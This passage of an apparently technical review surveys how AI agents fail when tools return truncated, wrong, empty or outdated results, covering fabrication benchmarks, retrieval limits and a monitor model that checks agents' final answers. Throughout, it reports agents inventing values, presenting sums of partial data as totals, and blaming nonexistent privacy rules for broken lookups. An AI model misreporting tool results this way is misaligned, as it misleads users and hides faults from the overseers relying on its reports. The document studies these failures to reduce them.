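Sehgal and colleagues therefore repaired the harness and then restored only the clipping. On faults that started a new process, the agent found the faulty process in 15 of 15 runs with clipping and 14 of 15 without, but it needed a median of 68 tool calls with clipping and 53 without. They then reversed the order of the fields, so that clipping removed the list containing the faulty process. They expected accuracy to fall, but the agent again succeeded in all 15 runs, this time with 76 calls. The faulty process was so active that it still appeared at the top of other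 tables.

A less obvious fault may leave the agent no other way to find the answer. In a recording from a production system, clipping removed all 128 records from the list that contained the faulty service. The agent identified the service in none of five runs with clipping and three of six without. These are too few runs to show how much clipping reduces accuracy, but they are consistent with clipping doing the most harm when the evidence appears in only one place. A check on whether something is safe to delete often depends on such evidence, like the one record that shows who still uses a disk.

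Other harnesses can lose information in the same way. Sehgal and colleagues examined seven software packages for building agents and found two with general-purpose functions that cut output by position. The function in langchain-core keeps the first 500 characters, and the one in smolagents removes the middle of any output longer than 20,000 characters. Three packages don't shorten tool output at all, so a long result can fill the context window.

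How often a length limit cuts off tool output depends on the tools. The coding agent SWE-agent truncates output at 100,000 characters by default, but *TurnCost* (2026) reports that the agent's median output is about 1,000 characters. Its tools return short excerpts of files and search results, so the limit rarely removes much.

Logs often don't contain enough information to tell whether a tool result was truncated. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on tool output, but its logs kept only a 2,000-character preview of each result. Determining whether the lower limit had ever removed anything would have required a record of each result's original length.

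### Whether the model learns of the cut

As in the snapshot example, a harness can discard the excess text or save the full output to a file, a choice that *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) also sets out. Anthropic documents how Claude Code handles several kinds of long output:

| Output | Default limit | What the model receives above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Successful text result from an external tool | 25,000 tokens or 50,000 characters | A message with the location of a file containing the full result |
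| Error message from an external tool | About 11,000 characters | The first and last 5,000 characters, with a marker giving the number removed |
| Successful shell command | A configurable number of characters | A preview and the location of a file |
| Text file | 25,000 tokens per read | The first page and a notice that the view is partial, or an error if the file exceeds 256 KB |
| Search for file names | 100 files | The 100 files and a flag showing that the list is incomplete |

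In each case, the model gets some sign that it hasn't seen everything. The limits for external tools are defaults, and Anthropic lets a tool's developer raise the character limit to 500,000 for results that need to be long, such as a database schema.

In its sample configuration for Codex, OpenAI describes the 12,000-token limit only as "tokens stored per tool output," which leaves unclear whether the model gets any indication that text is missing.

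The wording of a notice may matter too. In the coding runs that *TurnCost* analyzes, agents narrowed their next query after 76.9% of cuts with guidance and 44.0% of cuts with only a bare marker. The two kinds of notice may have appeared in different situations, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends replacing empty output with a message such as "(completed with no output)," because a blank response can look like a failure. But the message must be accurate. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code's text search reported "No files found" when its search program had rejected the pattern, even if the text was in the files. It now returns the error.

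A search that runs correctly can still be too narrow, like the AWS listing that omits disabled machine images. Claude Code's text search skips files that a project's version-control system is set to ignore. Developers often keep local settings and passwords in such files, so the search can miss the only reference to a storage volume.

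## Why agents notice errors but miss wrong content

Agents handle a tool failure much better when the response contains an error message. If the response reports success, the agent has to judge from the content whether something is wrong, and it often accepts a bad result. In an early study, *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, arithmetic problems with a wrong result from a broken calculator, such as 21 for (2 + 3) × 5. The models often copied the wrong result, even for problems they could solve without a calculator.

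Three experiments from the autumn of 2026 tested agents that call tools themselves. An instruction to check results seemed useless in one experiment, while a similar instruction worked very well in another, because the experiments measured different things.

### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks. The tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated services such as a file system, a travel-booking site and a trading account. Kraishan added a layer of code between the agent and these services that could cause one fault per trial.

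Three of the four fault types produced an error message: a timeout, a tool that was no longer available, and a parameter that seemed to have a new name. In the fourth, the call succeeded but the layer altered the result, for example changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A separate model then read the call, the result and what the agent wrote next. It judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without knowing whether there had been a fault.

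| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A normal result | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents' scores on the three kinds of explicit error were within a point of each other, although each kind calls for a different response. Timeouts and wrong values occurred equally early in the tasks, so timing doesn't explain the gap in scores between them.

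The 58.8% probably overstates how often agents catch wrong values. As the last row shows, they also treated more than a quarter of normal results as problems, so some of their reactions to wrong values were probably false alarms that happened to be right. If agents raise false alarms equally often whether or not a value is wrong, then among trials without a false alarm, they reacted to about 44% of the wrong values and 88% of the explicit errors.

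False alarms also make an agent's complaints hard to use. If one result in 100 is wrong and agents behave as they did here, only about 2% of their complaints will be about a wrong result.

Some of the misses may have been unavoidable. An agent can spot a fuel level that exceeds the tank's capacity, or a list that is shorter than it was a moment ago. But if it has never seen the full list, it can't tell from the list alone that an item is missing. The 58.8% therefore combines cases where the agent had the evidence it needed with cases where it may not have.

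Kraishan also compared the final state of the simulated services with the state the same model had reached without a fault. The two matched in 60.4% of trials with a wrong value, close to the 63.3% match between two fault-free runs, so wrong values had little measurable effect on the final state. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. However, an agent can leave the services in the right state and still give the user a wrong number. In a job like the snapshot cleanup, a wrong value could also determine what the agent deletes.

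### Answers when the tool never supplies the value

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what a model tells the user when it can't get the requested information. Their benchmark has 1,024 items across 16 fictional areas, such as banking, inventory and medical results. In each item, the user asks for an exact value, but every tool call returns the same unusable response, so the only correct answer is that the lookup failed.

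Suppose a user asks for a bank balance, and the tool reports success but returns `#Zx!!` as the value. The researchers sorted the possible answers under four labels:

| Label | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Honest report | The account service returned an unreadable value, so the balance isn't available. |
| Unfaithful refusal | I don't have access to account balances. (The tool exists to look them up.) |
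| Hedged answer | The balance appears to be `#Zx!!`, but this may be corrupted. |
| Fabrication | The balance is $4,182.30. Or: The balance is `#Zx!!`. |

Unfaithful refusals and fabrications both counted as dishonest. Here "dishonest" means that the answer didn't match the tool's response, and it doesn't imply an intention to deceive. The main results cover the 688 items for which the tool's description included the requested information, because for the other items a refusal that cited the tool's limits would have been true.

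The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned. It answered 14.1% of the items dishonestly, and the rate varied greatly with the type of failure.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | `error` | 0% |
| Timeout | `error` | 0% |
| Response cut off before the value | `ok` | 3.5% |
| Empty result | `ok` | 8.1% |
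| Response without the necessary field | `ok` | 14.0% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | `ok` | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | `ok` | 23.3% |
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | `ok` | 45.3% |

The average fabrication rate for the six failures with a status of `ok` is about 19%. The two highest rates occurred when other text appeared in place of the value. The 45.3% is not a rate of invented balances alone, because the label "fabrication" also covers repeating the placeholder "[REDACTED]", which most users would realize isn't a balance. Only one of 5,111 responses contained a hedged answer.

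Empty results are harder to judge. In an earlier test, Aarushi Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models empty, incomplete or malformed responses marked as successful. The test classified 56.6% of the answers as fabrications, but these include answers such as "no transactions found." An empty list could mean that there were no transactions or that the lookup failed, so it is safer to say that the tool returned no records.

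When Singh also added an instruction to prioritize privacy and data security, the share of answers that blamed a nonexistent policy rose from 0.25% to 3.95%. Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records. Such answers can hide the fault from the company as well as the user, because a broken lookup appears to be a privacy rule working correctly.

### Partial data and confident wrong answers

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases, a local web server and a command line. They planned a fault in each of 2,100 runs, using nine fault types, and gave every task an alternative route to the right answer. A separate model compared the agent's final answer with the correct one. An "honest failure" is a run in which the agent said the information was unavailable or gave no result.

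| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so success rate alone is a poor guide to how an agent fails. Fault type had a larger effect than choice of model. Agents fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1% when the system denied permission to read a file. They fabricated in 38.3% of runs when a call returned only part of the data. The rate for results that really were incomplete is probably higher, because in about a third of these runs the fault never occurred or changed nothing.

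In one run, an agent read half the rows of a sales table, added them correctly and reported the sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The true total was $48,750. "Fabrication" in this study therefore includes confident conclusions from incomplete data as well as invented values.

To check whether the content of a tool's response affected how often agents fabricated, Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the tool returned at the same point in the same tasks. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

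The results suggest that agents accept bad data when it first arrives and build their answers on it, which the researchers call "silent ingestion." With partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of runs. Repeating it would have returned equally damaged data, so the agent needed to suspect a problem and look elsewhere. Repeated failures do not seem to explain why agents invent answers, since agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it at most once.

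### A monitor that checks the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor using a second and stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent a correction, up to five times per run. When the agent submits an answer, the monitor applies these checks:

1. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match.
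2. For other answers, code looks for the main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of them appears.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
4. In the remaining cases, Sonnet judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once. The researchers chose code for most of this work because an earlier version, which asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, had rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

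The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of this gain may come from the stronger model's advice during the task. The effect also varied by agent. Claude Haiku's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

When the data was partial, the monitor cut the fabrication rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It starts supervising after an error appears, and it never acted in 224 of these 324 runs. Its final check can't catch the $32,000 answer because that is the correct sum of the rows the agent retrieved. To detect the mistake, the monitor would need information the agent didn't have, such as the number of rows in the full table.

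### Why one prompt helped and another did not

Kraishan added a line to the prompt telling agents to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. Detection of plausible wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Sethi and colleagues had much more success when they required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. The prompt told it to choose `FAILED` whenever the tool had not returned a usable value, and gave examples such as an empty result, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse.

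The two results are compatible because the models had to detect different problems. A model can recognize that `[REDACTED]` isn't a usable balance without access to the real balance. In Kraishan's trials, the tool returned a value that looked normal, so the agent needed something to compare it with to detect the error. A model could follow the retrieval-status instruction and still write `OK` above a plausible but wrong balance.

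The studies also measured different behavior. Kraishan recorded whether the agent wrote that something was wrong. Sethi and colleagues recorded whether the final answer was honest, which can improve even if the model gets no better at spotting failures. In their original prompt, they instructed the model to base its answer on the tool's value but gave no instructions for when the tool returned no value. None of the standard prompts they examined from nine software frameworks for building agents covered this case either.

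The researchers attribute the improvement to giving the model a permitted alternative to answering. Dishonesty remained at 4.51% and 6.54% with two other instructions that told the model to verify the response but didn't name a failed state. The examples in the retrieval-status prompt may also have helped, since they include several of the failures in the test.

An experiment by Kaynar and colleagues supports this account. They told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. With this instruction, fabrication fell sharply after permission errors but not after partial data.

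| Study | Instruction | Problem in the response | What the study measured | Without and with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Check whether each result is as expected | Plausible wrong value | Agent treated it as a problem | 60.6% → 59.6% |
| Sethi and colleagues | Declare `OK` or `FAILED` before answering | Error, or no usable value | Dishonest answers | 14.10% → 0.87% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Report unavailable data and never invent it | Permission error | Fabricated answers | 15% → 6% |
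| Kaynar and colleagues | The same | Partial data | Fabricated answers | 38% → 40% |
| Sun and colleagues | Verify the output, because the tool can be wrong | Wrong arithmetic | Correct answers from GPT-3.5 when it reasoned step by step | 46% → 81% |

The last row shows that a general warning can work when the model has another way to get the answer. GPT-3.5 could do the arithmetic itself, but an agent can't work out a customer's balance that way.

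The retrieval-status result doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. Every item in the benchmark had an unusable response, so a model that always declared failure would have scored perfectly. The 0.87% also comes from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the instruction helped when the researchers added it to the standard prompts of three frameworks. With CrewAI's prompt, for example, dishonesty fell from 28.29% to 6.09%.

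The harness can find the status line with a simple text search and withhold the answer if the agent reports a failure there. It should also withhold answers that lack the line, since between 45.8% and 49.1% of those were fabrications.

### Reasoning models and newer models

Kraishan tested three pairs of models, from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. In each pair, one version reasons at length before it acts and the other doesn't. After a fault, the reasoning versions were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat the result as a problem, but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. They were no better at reaching the right final state. The differences were clearest for Qwen, and three pairs are too few to support a general rule.

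The detection rate may be lower partly because Kraishan counted a problem as noticed only if the agent said so. A reasoning model may notice a problem and change course without mentioning it.

Models' reasoning shows that this gap can be large. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a code tool that returned wrong results for arithmetic. Two Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes gave the tool's wrong result as their answer. In those runs, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64% to 73% of the time.

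Reasoning still helped overall. The larger Qwen3 model adopted the code tool's wrong results 19.2% of the time with reasoning and 37.9% without it. Kaynar and colleagues also found that fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when their agents had to act without reasoning first. These two studies measured the final answer, so they are better evidence of whether reasoning protects the user than Kraishan's detection rate is. But a company can't assume that the reasoning version of a model will report the problems it finds.

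The three main experiments used mostly small or older models. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, on online commerce tasks. Each model took over a partly finished task whose history contained a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit error.

Depending on the model, the success rate was 72% to 83% with the correct value, 51% to 56% with an explicit error, and 28% to 40% with the wrong value. The models identified the wrong value and took steps to deal with it in only 21% to 34% of runs. This is a stricter test than Kraishan's, so the two detection rates aren't comparable.

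The models in this test could have recovered by repeating the original call, which would have returned the correct value. Zhang and colleagues then told three of the models to treat every result as potentially unreliable. The models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but their success rates improved only modestly, and Opus 4.8's didn't improve at all. Some models obtained the right data and then misused it, for example by merging two topics when the task called for choosing one.

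Agents make a similar mistake with web search. When Yang and colleagues altered search results to include plausible wrong answers, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted them about half the time. They did so 33% to 40% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without searching. A warning may not be enough to prevent this. In six other models, labeling the results as low in reliability reduced adoption only from 75.4% to 70.3%.

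Training may help explain why models handle explicit errors better than plausible wrong values, which give no cue that something failed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training that disabled tools or made them return error codes, then rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. In a test with broken browsing tools, 11% of its answers were deceptive, compared with 61% for the earlier o3 model.

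Models released since these tests may be better at spotting contradictions and acting on them, but they still can't tell that half a sales table is missing if nothing they receive indicates it.

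## What retrieval leaves out

Document search returns a few passages from a collection that may hold millions, so it leaves out most of the text. Suppose the agent cleaning up snapshots first looks up the company's retention policy. Section 2 allows staff to delete a snapshot 30 days after its source volume disappears. An appendix exempts snapshots that an outside auditor uses, a later amendment extends the wait to 60 days, and the legal department keeps a list of records that nobody may delete. The agent needs all four passages to judge a deletion, and the search can miss each one at a different step.

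### Splitting and embedding

The software first splits documents into passages. Fixed-length splitting cuts after a set amount of text, and *RegGuard* (2026), which describes a search assistant for drug regulation, warns that simple rules like this often break up clauses that belong together. Splitting at headings keeps a clause whole but still separates a rule from an exception in another section, and the passage with only the rule looks complete. *RAGSmith* (2025) gives the example of a manual that describes a safety override in section 2.3 and its exceptions in Appendix B.

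One way to recover missing context is to follow the document's cross-references. The software in *Think Inside the Chunk* (2026), built for a UN vehicle regulation, detects references to other paragraphs and tables so that a search can return the connected text together. This works only if someone wrote the reference. Often an appendix cites the rule it modifies but the rule doesn't cite the appendix, so following the rule's references won't lead to the appendix.

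The next step converts each passage into an embedding, which reflects the passage's topic better than what it says about that topic. "Staff may delete shared snapshots" and "staff may not delete shared snapshots" differ by one word, so their embeddings tend to be close. Similarly, if a company changes a policy from "30 days" to "60 days," both versions score almost the same against a question about the policy, as *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out.

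### A limit on what embeddings can return

Better training can't remove every such problem. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that an embedding of a given length can't support every possible search result. Take $n$ documents and suppose that for any choice of $k$ of them, some query should return exactly those $k$, with each one outscoring every other document by at least $2\gamma$. The number of values in each embedding, $d$, must then satisfy

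$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}.$$

The proof is geometric. Two queries that return different sets must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, and $d$ dimensions can hold only a limited number of points that far apart.

For a million documents and $\gamma = 0.1$, the bound is 52 values for results of 10 documents and 3,296 for results of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 values, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out retrieval for an agent that reads ten passages at a time. But the bound is only a minimum. When Weller and colleagues fitted embeddings directly to the correct answers, they needed more than 18 values to retrieve sets of two from 100 documents, although the bound was 4.

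A test called LIMIT has 50,000 short documents listing what people like and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?" Two documents answer each question. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents in their top 100. In a version with only 46 documents, the best model found fewer than 60% of the right documents in its top two. Twelve values per embedding are enough to solve that small version when the vectors are fitted to the answers, so the theorem doesn't explain the failure. The trained models use the values in their embeddings poorly for this kind of question.

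Keyword search came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, but its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when researchers replaced words in the documents with synonyms. A keyword search for "auditor" could miss an appendix about "external examiners" for the same reason. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly after reading all 46 documents in the small version, but reading every document is practical only for small collections.

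### The chance that every passage arrives

If each of the four policy passages has a 90% chance of being retrieved, and the chances are independent, the probability of retrieving all four is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, so about one search in three misses at least one. For a 90% chance of retrieving all four, each passage would need a 97.4% chance.

If an agent needs four passages and its search misses each one 10% of the time, the chance of getting all four depends on how the misses overlap, and they are rarely independent. When all four passages are in one document that the search either finds or misses as a whole, the agent gets the full set 90% of the time. When the passages compete for space in the results and no search misses more than one, the misses add up to 40% of searches, so the agent gets the full set only 60% of the time. A search limited to three passages can never return all four,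 however well it ranks them.

Repeated copies of a claim make agents less likely to find the primary evidence. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested three search agents on questions where a claim and its copies competed with that evidence. With one copy of the claim, 53% to 72% of runs reached the evidence. With eight copies, only 20% to 31% did, because the copies filled the top results and the agents stopped searching. Agents that did reach the evidence deferred to the claim no more often with eight copies than with one, so the harm came mainly from agents not finding the evidence.

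A passage can also be lost after the search finds the right page. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) traces supporting passages on pages that a search pipeline had retrieved, and describes cases in which the extraction step never passed them to the agent.

### Retrieval before an action

Real tasks can need far more than four passages. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank where agents look up policies and then change customers' accounts. The bank has 698 documents, and each of the 97 tasks requires 18.6 of them on average. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of finding each of 19 documents, it would find them all about 14% of the time. A task counts as solved only if the bank's database ends in the correct state.

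| What the agent could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No documents | About 2%, averaged over the models |
| All 698 documents in the context window | About 12% for the best models |
| Repeated searches or a command line | 25.5% for the best model |
| Only the documents the task requires | 39.7% for the best model |

In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card. The bank's policy for that card, combined with the customer's transaction history, requires the agent to cancel it instead. An agent that never finds the policy will freeze the card and have no reason to think it made a mistake.

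Missing documents explain only part of the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 18% to 25% of tasks when it had to find the right documents and 39.7% when it was given them, so it still failed about 60% of tasks when it had the necessary text. For instance, some agents filed a dispute before requesting a higher credit limit, although the bank automatically rejects such requests while a dispute is open. The models in this test date from late 2025, and newer ones may fail less often when they have the right documents.

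### Documents hidden by access filters

Companies restrict who can read which documents, and an agent usually has the same access as the person it serves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways to enforce these restrictions. The software can keep restricted documents in a separate index, filter passages by their labels during the search, or search everything and then remove forbidden passages. With the first two methods, the next-best passages fill the list, so the agent can't see that anything is missing. The third may return seven results instead of the usual ten, which is at most a weak sign that passages were removed.

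*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether models recognize when access restrictions have left their evidence incomplete. In one of its 72 tasks, an agent advises whether to go ahead with a business transaction. The documents it can read support proceeding with caution, but a restricted annex describes an uninsured liability that should block the deal.

The benchmark counts a response as unsafe if it looks complete and doesn't report the gap. Claude Haiku gave an unsafe response in 6 of 21 due-diligence tasks with missing evidence, GPT-4o in 1 of 21, and three other models in none. None of the five gave one on a set of audit tasks. These results are encouraging, but the models had a hint in the transaction task, where one of the readable documents mentions that restricted material is excluded. Without such a note, a model would have to guess that an annex exists, and it would be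 hard to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Old versions among the results

An outdated document can do more damage than a missing one because it gives the agent something definite to act on. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a question about one function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a program for running JavaScript. An ordinary search returns similar passages from versions 14, 15 and 16 that list different statuses for the function. A search system that tracks versions answered 90% of such questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary search.

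Old versions of documents often appear in search results because the software indexes everything in storage. *ContextNest* (2026) warns that searching a document store's full history can return superseded versions alongside current ones. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) gives a practitioner's account of a financial company whose agent could not reliably tell whether a rule on customer checks was still in force. After a failure, the company required a person to approve each document version before it entered the index, and added a check at retrieval that the version was the approved one.

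Agents seem to follow the current rule when they have it. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), agents working from a saved copy of a policy broke the current policy in 120 of 240 runs, but in only 1 of 240 after rereading the current policy. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found that stored memories can also return a revoked policy.

### Enough to answer, but not enough to act

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test for whether retrieved text is enough to answer a question. The context is sufficient if it supports a plausible, definitive answer. Applying the test doesn't require knowing the true answer. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied it to 115 difficult examples, it agreed with human labels on 93% of them. On one standard set of questions that require combining several facts, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient.

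Models also declined fewer questions when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. When the context was insufficient, 35% to 62% of answers were still correct, depending on the model and the questions, because of lucky guesses and what the models had learned in training. Declining every such question would therefore lose many correct answers.

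The definition of sufficient context has a more serious gap for an agent about to act, because context can be sufficient even when the answer it supports is wrong. For example, Section 2 of the retention policy is sufficient context for "May staff delete this snapshot after 30 days?", and it supports the answer yes. The appendix and the amendment would change that answer, but Section 2 counts as sufficient without them, so an agent with sufficient context could still delete the auditor's snapshot.

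Search tools make insufficient context harder to notice because they return the closest passages even when none is relevant. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the passages that answered 557 questions from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They compared the usual list of irrelevant results with a message that the search had found nothing reliable and the index might not contain the information.

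| Agents | Declined with ordinary results | Declined when the standing instructions required evidence | Declined after the "nothing reliable" message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 32% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 17% | 3% |

A warning placed above the usual passages had much less effect than the message, raising the first group's rate only to 29%. The two stronger models mostly ignored the message and answered from memory, getting 39% of the questions right. A model can reasonably fall back on memory for facts in Wikipedia, but not for a company's list of legal holds.

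The researchers sent the message exactly when the answer was missing, which a real tool can't do. The strictest detector they tried, a language model that judged each passage, caught 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions in tests with Qwen3-8B, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the answerable ones.

### What an empty result shows

Some searches do return nothing, especially database searches with exact filters. The tianpan.co blog post *No Results Is Not Absence* lists four possible causes besides real absence: the agent searched the wrong collection, the query was badly formed, the index lagged behind the records, or a permission filter hid the match. Similarly, the first-match lookup in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* can't establish that there is no second record, even when there isn't one.

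How much an empty result proves depends on two numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that the record exists before the search, and $r$ the search's recall, meaning the chance that it finds the record if the record exists. Assuming the search never returns a false match, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{empty}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}.$$

| Chance before the search | After an empty result, recall 50% | Recall 90% | Recall 99% |
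|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

The bottom row applies to a customer who quotes an order number and a delivery date. Even if the search finds nine out of ten existing orders, there is still almost a one in two chance that the order exists when the search returns nothing, so "we have no record of your order" is a poor reply.

The top row fits the snapshot, which had a 1% chance of being in use before the search. With the costs used earlier, deleting is cheaper than keeping only if that chance falls below about 0.2%. An empty result justifies deletion if the search has 90% recall, but not if it has 50%. The recall that matters is the search's recall for this kind of record in this collection. If the agent searched the wrong account, recall is zero and the chance stays at 1%.

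Agents often skip this reasoning. *SciExplore* (2026) describes an agent that looked for mutations linked to a brain condition, saw no direct match on the first page of results and concluded that no evidence existed. In further tests of the people-search service that silently rejects ordinary department names, Li and colleagues followed 94 runs that ended with zero results. Agents wrongly told the user that nothing existed in 41% of these runs, and in 28% they said so without hedging.

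*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes labeling each lookup as resolved, empty, failed or stale, and treating an empty lookup as proof of absence only if the source covers everything relevant.

### When searching again helps

The strongest objection to the calculations above is that an agent can run more than one query. If a second query has an independent 90% chance of finding each passage that the first one missed, the chance of finding all four rises from 66% to $0.99^4$, or about 96%. Rewording the query can produce this gain when the first one failed because of its wording, as with "auditor" and "external examiner."

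Running more queries can't find records that every query misses for the same reason. Suppose a permission filter hides 5% of the relevant records, and each query independently finds 90% of the rest. One query misses 14.5% of the records and two miss about 6%, but a hundred still miss 5%. In the runs that Li and colleagues followed, 11 of the 94 agents tried another filter value, and none recovered. In three examples, agents replaced "information security" with "security," and two of them then tried "cybersecurity" or "infosec," but the service's name for the department was "it." One agent removed the filter, and the search returned 42.6 million people. The agent should then have doubted a count of zero, but it guessed another name that didn't work.

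More searching seems to reduce the share of failures caused by missing evidence. *SearchAuditor* (2026) compared eight agents and attributed 22.8% of all failures to decisive evidence that the agent never retrieved. The share was 29% to 33% for agents that searched little and 16% to 19% for those that searched a lot. This share can also fall because other errors become more common, and the heavy searchers more often mishandled candidate answers or overlooked a requirement.

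Agents can also fail to open a relevant document that their search returns. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) compared two kinds of search on 540 questions. With the weaker one, agents answered 61.7% of the questions wrong after searches that never returned the target paper. Keyword search cut that figure to 11.9%, but on another 51.3% of the questions, the paper appeared in the results and the agent answered wrong without opening it. Correct answers rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%.

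An agent also needs a reason to search again, which is the harder problem. In *CAVEAT* (2026), shopping agents looked for the best product that met a customer's requirements. In all 50 of its failed runs on the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought an acceptable product when a better one was listed further down. Training can make this problem worse. *EchoSpec* tested a small model on questions whose evidence researchers had deleted. The model declined 47% of these questions before it was trained to search, and between 3% and 14% after 100 training steps.

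A harness can instead supply the reason to keep searching. In *Harness-Search* (2026), a separate checker tries to write the answer whenever the agent is about to stop. If the evidence doesn't support the answer, the checker identifies the gap and sends the agent back to search. This works when the attempt exposes a gap, such as a missing date or an unsupported link between two facts. It is less likely to help with the retention policy, because section 2 alone supports a complete answer. Requiring the agent to search for exceptions, amendments and legal holds before every deletion would prompt the missing queries, but an agent that isn't allowed to read the legal department's list would still need to ask someone who is.

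## When the system changes between reading and acting

An agent can receive every relevant fact and still do harm if one of them changes before it acts. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts as if it hadn't. It is an old problem in ordinary software, where a program may check who owns a file and open the file a moment later, but the delay is usually much longer with an agent.

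Suppose a company saves dated snapshots of a dataset. Promoting a snapshot makes it the copy that other programs use, and company rules allow this only if the snapshot has passed validation.

| Seconds | What the agent does | State of the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads the record | Passed validation, version 17 |
| 0 to 6 | The model works out the next step | Still version 17 |
| 6 | The model is still working | A second validation run fails, and the record moves to version 18 |
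| 10 | The harness sends the request to promote the snapshot | Failed validation, version 18 |
| 10.1 | Receives a success message | In use, with faulty data |

The tool response was complete and accurate when it arrived, so a check for missing or malformed content would pass. Ten seconds later, the snapshot may have failed, and the agent can't tell from the response whether it has. Promotion is valid only if the snapshot is still good.

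### Why slow inference widens the gap

Ordinary code can check a record and write to it within a millisecond. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, put a single reasoning step of an agent that operates a web browser at 5 to 15 seconds. If a record changes at random, $\lambda$ times per second on average, the chance that it changes at least once during a gap of $t$ seconds is

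$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Suppose a record changes once an hour on average. If an agent acts 10 seconds after reading it, the chance that the record has changed in between is about 0.28%. If the agent waits an hour for a person's approval, the chance is 63%. Many of these changes will be harmless, but the agent can't tell which ones without reading the record again.

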